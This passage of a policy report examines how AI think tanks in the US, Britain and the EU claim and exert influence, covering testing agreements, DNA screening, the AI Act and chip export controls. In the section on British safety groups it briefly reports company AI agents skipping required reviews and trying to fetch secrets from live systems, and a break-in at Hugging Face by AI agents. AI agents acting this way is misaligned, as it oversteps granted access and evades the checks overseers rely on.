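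The main dispute was over the length of the review. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the final 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, called the change a "game changer" because companies could do the review alongside their other preparations and release on time. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes him adding that government lawyers had told him the 30 days included weekends.

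On the day of the order, OpenAI called for stricter oversight, with independent audits and compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons, since compulsory reviews would favour large companies and might keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

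The government still used compulsion despite the voluntary system. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. The department lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Developers would probably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer for a review.

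The administration finished the voluntary framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord does not support turning these promises into law immediately. Trump also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which may explain the new name of FAI's policy course.

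### CAISI's agreements with five developers

On 5 May, about a month before the order, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to MeriTalk, it had signed similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. FAI counts these five companies, but not Meta, as the leading American developers.

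The agreements let government staff test models before and after public release. Developers often supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tests can take place in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

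NIST describes any resulting improvements to a company's products as voluntary. CAISI can warn a developer about a dangerous ability, but the announcement mentions no power to delay the release. The June order gave CAISI only a small part in the new cyber reviews. The National Security Agency makes the decisions and consults several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

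### The letter on synthetic DNA

Laboratories can buy DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. This speeds up vaccine research, but someone could also buy pieces of a dangerous virus. On 3 June 2026, the day after Trump signed the order, an open letter called on Congress to make companies check these requests. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. *Open Letter* (2026), from the biotechnology news magazine GEN, names IFP and FAI as the two main organisers.

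The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) calls for DNA companies, and manufacturers of machines that make DNA, to look for worrying sequences and confirm that the customer is legitimate. Its signatories also want companies to keep records so that investigators can connect the orders if a buyer splits a virus into short pieces that each look harmless.

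The letter's signatories accept that the evidence on present-day risk from AI is mixed, but argue that screening would be worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI. This position helped attract signatories who usually disagree, including Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, the free-market economist Alex Tabarrok, and Sayash Kapoor, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI.

Fortune (2026) described the chief executives as asking for safeguards against a threat that their own technology helped create. However, the new duties would fall on DNA companies, so an AI developer could sign without accepting any limit on its models. Several DNA companies signed too. Many of the largest already screen orders voluntarily, so a legal requirement would mainly affect competitors that don't.

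The idea was also well established. DNA companies had formed a consortium for voluntary screening in 2009, and the AI Action Plan would have required institutions with federal research funding to buy from companies that screen. The letter went further by asking for a law covering all customers, but it also praised legislation already under way. IFP and FAI can reasonably take credit for assembling the signatures, but that doesn't show whether the signatures changed any legislator's mind.

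### Why credit is hard to assign

FAI's accounts of the letter differ slightly. On the page with the full text, FAI calls its scholars co-organisers. In its quarterly update, FAI says three of them "led" the letter and does not mention IFP. Nothing in the update is false, but a reader who saw only the update would give FAI more of the credit.

Think tanks have good reasons to present their work this way. Donors can recognise an executive order more easily than they can judge the quality of a comment to NIST. FAI's update, addressed to a "friend of FAI", also offers tickets and sponsorships for a gala. Officials, by contrast, usually prefer to credit their superiors. NIST attributed the terms of CAISI's agreements to directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan. A think tank that had helped would be unlikely to be named in such an announcement.

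Many organisations may also make the same proposal, and officials may have decided on it before reading any of their work. A think tank's advice can then match the result without having influenced it. RAND's claim that its work had "informed" President Biden's AI order has the same weakness.

Lists of successes also leave out the failures. If a think tank makes 100 recommendations a year and the government would have adopted 15 of them anyway, it can report 15 successes without having influenced anything. IFP's submission is useful as evidence because, unlike a typical quarterly update, it includes the requests that failed as well as those that succeeded.

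Think tanks can also claim less credit than they deserve. One that persuades an official to drop a bad idea has no resulting policy to point to, and one that helps on condition of secrecy can't mention its role.

### Three tests

The first test is to compare the think tank's text with the agency's. A shared topic is weak evidence of influence, but a shared unusual phrase, number or mistake is stronger evidence if the think tank published it first and the two didn't both copy it from another source.

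An odd phrase shared by a proposal and official guidance is much stronger evidence of influence than a shared popular idea. As an invented example, suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the proposal influenced the guidance. The reader estimates that the odd phrase would appear in the guidance 60% of the time if the proposal had influence and 2% of the time if it had none. Finding the phrase raises the chance of influence to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.016), or about 88%. If the two documents share only a popular idea, which would appear 90% of the time with influence and 60% of the time without it, the chance rises only to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%.

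The second test, process tracing, follows documents and meetings to see whether an idea could have travelled from the think tank to the decision. Timing can rule out a claim, because a paper published after a decision can't have influenced it. Publication before the decision is only weak evidence of influence, since many papers come out before any given decision. An email showing that an official pasted a think tank's paragraph into a draft would be close to proof, but few such emails become public, so not finding one proves little.

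The third test is to ask what would have happened without the think tank. Nobody can observe this directly, but the policy is more likely to have happened anyway if officials had promised it before the think tank proposed it, richer groups were asking for the same thing, or an event forced the decision. It also helps to ask the question separately about the decision to act and the details of the policy. Mythos would probably have led to some executive order regardless of what think tanks wrote, but a think tank could still have affected whether testing was voluntary.

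### Five of FAI's claims

The claims below run from the strongest evidence of influence to the weakest.

| What happened | How FAI describes its part |
|---|---|
| A House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | King "provided technical assistance" |
| The White House's environmental council issued guidance on exemptions from review | Thomas Hochman's proposals "were reflected in" it |
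| CAISI signed testing agreements with three more developers | This "delivers on what Dean urged" |
| Trump ordered a voluntary system for testing models | This "reflects the case Dean has made" |
| The government announced $2 billion for quantum computing companies | This "validates the case" that two FAI scholars had made |

King's claim comes first because it names a person, a bill and something he did, which committee staff could confirm. The bill targets unauthorised distillation, which is training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers without permission. His help probably affected the bill's details more than its progress, because the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously and the AI companies it would protect had good reason to support it.

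The claim about environmental guidance would be easy to check by comparing the guidance with Hochman's earlier proposals. Agencies can exempt a type of project from full review if it "normally" has no significant effect. The new guidance defines "normally" as "considerably more often than not", and it lets agencies base new exemptions on past findings that projects did little harm. If Hochman had proposed that definition first, the match would be strong evidence of his influence, because the phrase is unusual. The update quotes the guidance but not his proposals, so it shows only that FAI likes the result. The administration had been loosening environmental reviews since 2025, and IFP had also asked for more exemptions. Hochman is therefore more likely to have influenced the details of the guidance than the decision to issue it.

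Ball wanted CAISI to reach testing agreements with every major developer, and by May it had one with each of the five that FAI counts. But two of the agreements dated from 2024, so extending them to other companies was an obvious next step. The update gives no date for his recommendation, and anything he wrote after 5 May came too late to influence the agreements. The AI Action Plan links Ball to the agreements more convincingly. NIST credits the plan, which called for testing models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and Ball had drafted most of it. But he did so as a White House official and returned to FAI only after the plan was published, so most of any credit he deserves belongs to his time in government.

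The executive order partly matches Ball's views. FAI reports that he wanted voluntary agreements to test models for catastrophic cyber and biological abilities, and opposed a compulsory licence. The order makes testing voluntary and rules out a licence, but its tests cover only cyber abilities. Trump acted when he did because of Mythos, and the 30 days came from the dispute between officials and industry. Ball's strongest claim to credit is for the choice of a voluntary system. Axios reported in early May that the options included a formal government review, and that some officials preferred early access without a power to block releases. The claim would be much stronger if a memo or meeting showed those officials relying on his argument. Without that evidence, the administration's long-standing dislike of regulation explains the choice well enough.

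The quantum claim comes last because FAI doesn't say in it that it influenced the government. Over the previous year, Joshua Levine and Prineha Narang had argued for American leadership in quantum technology, including in a four-part series of articles. The government then announced investments in seven quantum computing companies and two factories. Those companies stood to gain far more from the money than FAI did and could have lobbied for it themselves. The announcement also doesn't show that Levine and Narang were right, because governments sometimes put large sums into technologies that fail.

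## How the work differs in Britain and the European Union

An American think tank that fails to persuade one congressional committee can try the other chamber, the White House or an agency. British think tanks have fewer alternatives, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants and can do a great deal without passing any. A proposal can become policy within months if the right minister supports it, but it usually fails if only backbenchers do.

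The campaign group ControlAI drafted a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one has no government backing, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes. MPs often use such bills to draw attention to a subject, and ControlAI may have expected nothing more.

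### Sentinel and the AI Security Institute

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI), founded by the former prime minister, is the clearest British example of influence through ministers. In June 2023, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) set out a plan for Britain to lead in AI. Blair's co-author, William Hague, is a former leader of the Conservatives, the party then in power. They wanted both speed and safety. For example, they proposed that the government make its planned increase in public computing power ten times larger, but that anyone using a lot of it should have to show they were using it responsibly.

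Blair and Hague's main safety proposal was a national laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. It would develop ways to test, interpret and contain the most capable models while working out how to regulate them. It would also follow the technology closely enough to judge when superintelligent abilities might be less than two years away, and could then help to coordinate a slowdown. Finally, it would fund kinds of AI that are easier to understand and control than large language models. They did not want the laboratory to advance capabilities unless safety improved too.

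| Proposal, June 2023 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The head of the government's AI taskforce reports directly to the prime minister | The government had already announced this, with the technology secretary as a second superior |
| A state laboratory tests the most capable models | The AI Security Institute does this |
| The laboratory has enough money to work at the frontier; Google DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year is the reference | The institute has roughly $80 million a year |
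| Companies hand over model details, by pledge or by law | Companies decide what access to give |
| The laboratory becomes the "brain" of an international regulator | No such regulator exists, but the institute is preparing international standards for discussion |

Ministers announced the taskforce in March 2023, and Blair and Hague discussed it as an existing body, so TBI can't take credit for it. That spring, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described its reporting line and allocated the money to AI infrastructure and public-service procurement, though it also mentioned safety. The emphasis had changed by June, when ministers appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put safety research first.

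That is closer to Sentinel, but ministers had other reasons to adopt a similar plan. In May, hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Blair and Hague probably made a government laboratory easier to defend across party lines rather than originating the idea. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in 2025.

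Blair and Hague were also too pessimistic about money. They thought it better to fund no laboratory than one too small to matter globally. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American testing body's budget at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's. The British institute therefore has far less than a tenth of Blair and Hague's reference sum, yet it is one of the leading bodies of its kind. A laboratory that also had to invent new forms of AI would have needed much more.

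Their worry about access has proved better founded. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and offered it only to vetted American organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in Nation.Cymru's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. By October the institute again had early access to major American models. A British think tank can get its government to set up a testing laboratory quickly, but that government has little power over companies in California.

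### Faster adoption in public services

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) has since concentrated on getting the state to use AI. Its *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI*, published in January 2026, argues that services can do more without necessarily employing more people. An earlier TBI paper put the possible savings at tens of billions of pounds a year and suggested that about 1.15 million public-sector jobs, or one in five, could go.

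In September 2026 the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) proposed AI systems at the centre of government that would spot threats and simulate a policy's consequences before ministers committed to it. Politicians would still make the decisions. The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026) reports Blair's view that governments must deal with the dangers, but that countries which fail to absorb a technological revolution suffer a growing disadvantage. He no longer gives the two aims equal weight, as he and Hague roughly did in 2023. TBI's paper on a British AI bill, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, stresses that there is little agreement on which risks are most urgent and what binding rules they need.

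In a YouGov poll cited in the same article in The National, 61% of Britons supported slowing AI development. An earlier TBI survey of more than 3,700 adults found that 38% saw AI mainly as an economic risk and 20% as an opportunity, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. TBI treated this distrust as a barrier to adoption that the government should overcome, but it could equally be a reason to adopt AI more selectively.

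TBI's access to ministers and officials is unusually well documented because journalists obtained government records under freedom of information law. In *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair*, Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin follow one proposal through the health department. In May 2024, TBI recommended creating a "single front door" to National Health Service (NHS) data and hosting the data outside the NHS. Within two months of Labour's election win that July, a senior health official had met TBI's health policy director, Charlotte Refsum, and asked for her help with a public consultation. Refsum then joined a government working group on data and technology for Labour's ten-year NHS plan, and the finished plan contained both ideas.

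This is better evidence of influence than a think tank usually has, because a TBI director was in the group that advised on the plan. It does not show what the department would have done without her.

TBI also paid Tom Westgarth's salary while he worked in the small government team behind the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. In another case, TBI hired the senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme and immediately lent them back to the same job. Shone (2026), in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, calls this a potential loophole in the rules on former officials who use their connections to lobby. TBI had a well-known position on the policy Westgarth was helping to write, whereas the American fellowships choose people for general training.

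The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026) cites an audit that found 75% of the plan's proposals had been delivered after about a year. In the United States, two years of work on pausing state AI laws had by then produced no statute. The comparison slightly favours Britain, because much of the British plan needed only money and instructions to officials, while overriding state laws requires an act of Congress.

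### Larry Ellison's money

Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, has given or pledged at least £257 million to TBI through his foundation since 2021. Lighthouse Reports (2025), which investigated with Geoghegan and colleagues, traced the money through TBI's accounts and American non-profit records. TBI has more than 900 staff and works in at least 45 countries. Its turnover in 2023 was $145.3 million. That year, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) and Policy Exchange, two of Britain's best-known think tanks, had incomes of around £4.3 million.

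The reporters interviewed 29 current and former employees, most of them anonymously. Some described joint retreats with Oracle and said they felt pulled into selling technology. A former senior adviser called the two organisations "inseparable" on technology policy, and two employees recalled that colleagues had begun to cut the sections on risks from their draft reports. If they are right, TBI was giving safety less weight internally before outsiders could see any change. Although people who leave because they dislike a donor are more likely to talk to reporters than those who are happy to stay, 29 interviews are hard to dismiss.

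Oracle has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022. In an August 2024 paper, TBI found "good reasons" to build new digital health records on a system Oracle already ran, and called a rival product from Palantir controversial.

TBI replied that it and Oracle are separate and that it promotes no company's commercial interests. It said it works with Oracle to support some of the world's poorest countries, and that governments alone choose their suppliers. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, said there was no conflict of interest and that donations were ringfenced, meaning reserved for particular purposes. A think tank can still want further donations from a company whose past gifts were ringfenced.

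Blair's enthusiasm for AI seems sincere and could explain most of TBI's positions without any influence from Ellison. It explains TBI's preference for Oracle's system less well, although it often makes sense for a health service to build on what it already uses.

A newer problem is TBI's own "AI Incubator", which has been developing tools to help political leaders make decisions since spring 2025. *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* (Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva) cites staff who said TBI hopes to sell the tools to governments, particularly in the Gulf. The staff also said that Ellison was going to fund the project but decided against it, so TBI took money from its other work. TBI had lost £3.2 million in 2024. It declined to comment on the article.

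One of the Incubator's two heads, Laura Gilbert, represents TBI on a panel that advises the Treasury on spreading AI through the public sector. *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the others at its first meeting included executives from IBM and the AI company Faculty, which openly take part as businesses. The simulation systems that TBI recommended in September 2026 also resemble what the Incubator was developing. There is no sign that TBI has sold such a tool to the British government, but once a think tank has a product, officials have to judge its advice partly as advice from a supplier.

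### British organisations that press for safeguards

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on extreme risks, including those from AI and biotechnology. Part of its money comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience general support*, published by the funder, reports a grant of £4 million over three years, with up to £3 million more to match other donations.

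The Centre tries to get ministers to prepare for emergencies. It first called for a system for reporting AI incidents, because the technology department might otherwise never hear about failures in public services or harm from AI companions (UKAuthority, *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*). In September 2025 it proposed emergency powers to make companies share information and to restrict public access to a dangerous model. Its researchers argued that the government could not intervene in a crisis without these powers, and that companies' voluntary commitments were a poor substitute (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*).

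A year later the government rejected a power to shut down AI models in an emergency, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. That is true of development, but the power would still be useful if a model running in a British data centre were attacking British hospitals.

The Centre's ideas on information did better. In October 2026 ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that they would look at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. The House of Lords has since added a clause on AI agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let the government gather information after an incident caused by a loss of control over an agent. Miller, in *Cyber security*, complains that reporting a near miss would remain voluntary. His own company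 has found its agents skipping required reviews and, once, trying to fetch secrets from live systems. He also says many people trace the clause to the summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The break-in is a likelier cause than a think tank report, though the Centre had asked for more information about incidents long before it happened.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people and society, mostly comments on government proposals. Its public policy lead, Nuala Polo, pointed out that the October measures contained no timetable, no new regulatory power and no duty on AI developers. She told ITPro that any reporting rule might cover only the hospitals and utilities that suffer an incident (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). MPs and journalists can use such criticism to press ministers, but ministers can ignore it more easily than advice they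 have asked for.

IPPR comes closer to having a dual mandate. In April 2026 it proposed "AI directionism", under which the government would steer AI towards public benefits, as an alternative to both uncritical acceleration and outright resistance. It wants to send AI engineers into schools and hospitals, and to change taxes so that firms gain more from making workers productive than from replacing them. It is mainly concerned with who benefits from AI, whereas IFP and the Centre worry more about misuse.

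In late November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved closer to the safety groups' position. He called for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, and promised to make this the priority of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies. He relied on a briefing from the AI Security Institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute gives British ministers their own technical adviser, which Congress has lacked since it closed the Office of Technology Assessment. British think tanks therefore have less explaining to do about the models and can concentrate more on what the government should do.

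### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

Access to one government matters less in Brussels. The European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each amend it before negotiating a common text. Technical committees later write the standards that companies use to comply. Organisations and their opponents can both try again at the next stage if they lose at an earlier one.

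The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by intended use. A program for screening job applicants would face strict duties, but a model that could do that and many other tasks had no obvious place in the scheme. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, argued in 2021 that the Act should cover such general-purpose systems. Otherwise, it said, a small company building on someone else's model would be responsible for faults it could not fix. Google and Microsoft wanted most of the responsibility to rest with whoever put the model to a risky use.

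A Council draft of the EU's AI Act in late 2021 mostly exempted general-purpose systems, and another in 2022 gave their makers duties. The European Parliament added its own rules in June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. That autumn The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed tiered duties, stricter for riskier models. France, Germany and Italy then tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral.

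The deal reached in December 2023 sets two tiers of rules. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, though the requirements are lighter for open-source models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. These rules resemble what both non-profits had asked for. The Future of Life Institute raised the problem more than a year before ChatGPT was released, but ChatGPT probably did more than any position paper to convince legislators that the problem was real.

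The argument continued after the Act passed, because it left much of the detail to a code of practice and to technical standards. Independent experts drafted the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. Standards committees meet for years, and large companies can afford to keep an engineer on them far more easily than small think tanks can. Le Goff (2025), in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*, warns that industry may capture both standards bodies and think tanks.

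The EU's transparency register makes some of this influence visible. A non-commercial organisation on the register must declare its budget and main sources of funding, and name any donor who gives both more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of its budget. The Commission also publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. A donor disclosure rule like the EU's would have revealed the largest donors to Build American AI, whose funding is still in dispute.

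Britain publishes lists of ministers' meetings every quarter, but only freedom of information requests revealed what Blair had told the technology secretary in private. Similarly, the EU register can show that a think tank met a commissioner's staff about the AI Act, but not which amendment it proposed or whether anyone used it.

### The delay of 2026

In November 2025, before the Act's strictest duties took effect, the Commission proposed postponing some of them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. The part on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), less than a week before many of the duties on high-risk systems were due to apply.

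Those duties, which cover uses such as recruitment and credit checks, will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the standards they needed to comply. This is a fair reason to wait, but it gives companies an incentive to delay the standards, because they help to write them and have now seen that late standards can postpone the law. Digital-rights groups opposed the package, which delays protection by 16 months for people rejected for a job by an algorithm.

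National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the change for a general pause. The duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025. The amendment also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

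Le Goff, writing about AI's environmental effects, thinks that European think tanks generally favour soft regulation, in line with the Commission's wish to make Europe a leader in AI. His examples are work by two Brussels think tanks, Bruegel and the Centre on Regulation in Europe, and he co-wrote the Centre's report. His remark is an insider's impression and can't show how think tanks as a whole lined up on the delay. OpenAI's grants to two other Brussels think tanks can't explain what they said about the delay either, because the company announced the grants three weeks after the amendment took effect.

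### Which methods travel

Think tanks on both sides of the Atlantic influence policy by lending staff and by preparing plans before anyone wants them. The Future of Life Institute prepared early in Brussels with its work on general-purpose models, as IFP and FAI did in Washington with the testing proposals they had ready when Mythos appeared.

Drafting a whole bill is less useful in Britain and the EU than in the United States. Dean Ball could publish a draft statute and hope that any member of Congress would pick it up. In Britain the government's own lawyers draft the bills that are likely to pass, and in the EU only the Commission can normally propose one. Amendments are more useful in both places. A Liberal Democrat peer's amendment put the British shutdown power in a form that could be voted on, and European organisations routinely send suggested wording to members of the European Parliament.

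Europe has no real counterpart to the American bargain that trades federal safety rules for limits on state laws. The AI Act applies directly in every EU member state and already prevents them from adding many rules of their own, so developers have less to gain from such a bargain. Their equivalent of a learning period is a later deadline for complying with the Act. Britain has no state AI laws to override.

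Support from both parties helps bills pass in Congress. A British government with a majority doesn't need opposition votes, but support from both main parties makes the next government less likely to undo its work. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Security Institute, Labour then gave it more money, and it has now operated under three prime ministers.

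## Where the two aims pull an organisation apart

Some proposals, such as monitoring sewage for new viruses, let a think tank both promote AI and reduce its risks. The two aims conflict over selling advanced AI chips to China, because each sale earns money for an American company but also gives a rival more computing power. A think tank that wants American AI to spread quickly, but also wants to keep dangerous abilities from adversaries, has to decide which aim matters more or let its staff decide for themselves.

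### Chips and the machines that make them

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) lets its staff decide their own positions. In November 2025 Samuel Hammond wrote an article against selling Nvidia's best chips to China. Later that month Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told a House subcommittee that controls on chipmaking equipment cost American companies a lot and did little to restrain China. Ball wanted to keep the controls and close the gaps in them.

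The most important equipment is the lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon wafers with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, and in 2019 President Trump persuaded the Dutch government to block its sale to Chinese chipmakers. ASML also makes almost all of an older kind, which can produce both ordinary chips and chips nearly as advanced as the best. The Dutch let certain Chinese firms buy some of these older machines to make ordinary chips. Ball says that the machines then go into storage or onto advanced production lines, and that every AI chip Huawei makes depends on them.

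American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make other tools that chip factories need for jobs like etching and cleaning. US rules largely forbid them to sell these tools to Chinese firms, but Japan's Tokyo Electron is allowed to sell tools that do the same work. Ball called this "the worst of both worlds". Suppose Chinese factories want 60 etching tools from American companies and 40 from a Japanese one. If the United States bans its companies from selling and the Japanese company picks up 50 of the lost orders, the American companies lose 60 sales but China is only 10 tools short. If Japan joined the ban, the American companies would still lose 60 sales, but China would be 100 tools short.

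Ball wanted the United States to try diplomacy first. If that didn't work soon, he wanted it to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods that contain American technology or are made directly with it. In his statement to the same hearing, *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also called for stronger controls on equipment.

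Hammond was more concerned with the chips themselves. In The American Conservative's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing*, he wrote that Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 has roughly 2.5 times the training throughput of the older H200. He also warned about the B30A, a chip for China that amounts to half of Nvidia's best chip at half the price. The B30A falls below the performance limit for a single chip, but a Chinese company could buy two. Like Ball, Hammond also wanted stronger controls on chipmaking equipment.

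Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* summarises the case for chip sales to China. Supporters argue that it is better to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's programming tools, because if the United States cuts them off, they will turn to Huawei and help it build a complete alternative. Ball took this risk seriously and told the subcommittee that chip controls threatened the worldwide community of developers on which Nvidia's and AMD's lead depends. Hammond does not weigh it in the article.

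AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* disputes the comparison that supporters of exports make between chips and Huawei's 5G networks. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's software too, whereas a company that buys Nvidia's chips can run anyone's AI models on them, including Chinese ones. This is a good reply to the hope that chip buyers will adopt American models, but a weaker one to the point about programming tools, because developers who have written programs for Nvidia's chips have to rework them for Huawei's.

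The argument for selling chips also depends on how well the equipment controls work. If China can buy the machines it needs, it will eventually make its own AI chips, and refusing to sell it Nvidia chips will gain only a little time. If it can't, Huawei will struggle to replace them, and refusing to sell them will have a bigger effect. Ball's proposal would therefore make Hammond's more effective.

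FAI's two aims conflict more sharply over sales to other countries. In early 2026 it published a plan by four outside researchers for exporting American AI technology to treaty allies and "critical swing states in the Global South". Such exports are consistent with refusing to sell to rivals as long as the buyers keep the computing power for themselves, but Chinese companies have been renting it from data centres in Southeast Asia. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Anyone who wants both exports and security has to decide how much Chinese use of exported chips is acceptable.

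The Foundation for American Innovation (2025) listed Ball's testimony and Hammond's article in the same quarterly letter without saying how they fit together. Because FAI leaves positions to individuals, each could make his case without negotiating over the wording. But legislators who wanted to know whether FAI would approve a particular sale had no FAI position to cite. They soon had reason to ask, because in December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Chinese firms could previously buy legally, according to an estimate in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

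Other think tanks took clearer positions. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute opposed the AI Overwatch Act, a bill to restrict chip exports, because he thought it would make American companies less competitive and the country could lose its lead. Sobolik (2026), writing for the Hudson Institute, replied that the controls did not seem to be doing Nvidia material harm. The Institute for Progress (IFP) worked on the narrower question of whether H200 sales would take chips from American buyers. Licensing officials must refuse exports that would, so IFP published a method for checking. It gives officials something they can measure, though it can't settle how much Chinese access to accept.

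Congress has moved towards Hammond's side. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, over the objections of the White House adviser David Sacks, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. None of them is law yet. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act, which covers equipment, would have officials negotiate with allies and then impose controls on foreign companies, the order Ball proposed. The similarity is weak evidence of his influence, since governments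 usually try persuasion before compulsion, and Nvidia had lost much support in Washington for other reasons.

### Access and candour

A think tank needs access to officials, which gives it a reason to soften what it tells them. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, has been unusually open about this pressure. The Center was a small 501(c)(4) that told Congress directly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and he was startled by how many aides had never heard the idea. To meet more of them, the Center held panels on subjects they already cared about, such as AI and music or AI and education. Green-Lowe thought that looking closely at any part of AI usually reveals some of its more serious risks. But an aide could also learn about copyright at a panel on music without hearing about dangers such as engineered viruses.

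The Center also revised its model bill in April 2025 to appeal to Republicans. The new version relied less on government administration and left most of the checking to private auditors, but it kept the bill's strongest power, which let the government block a dangerous model.

Access also required secrecy. Green-Lowe wrote that three congressional offices had accepted the Center's edits to their bills, but that naming the offices would seriously breach Washington's norms. Outsiders therefore could not check one of the Center's best claims of success.

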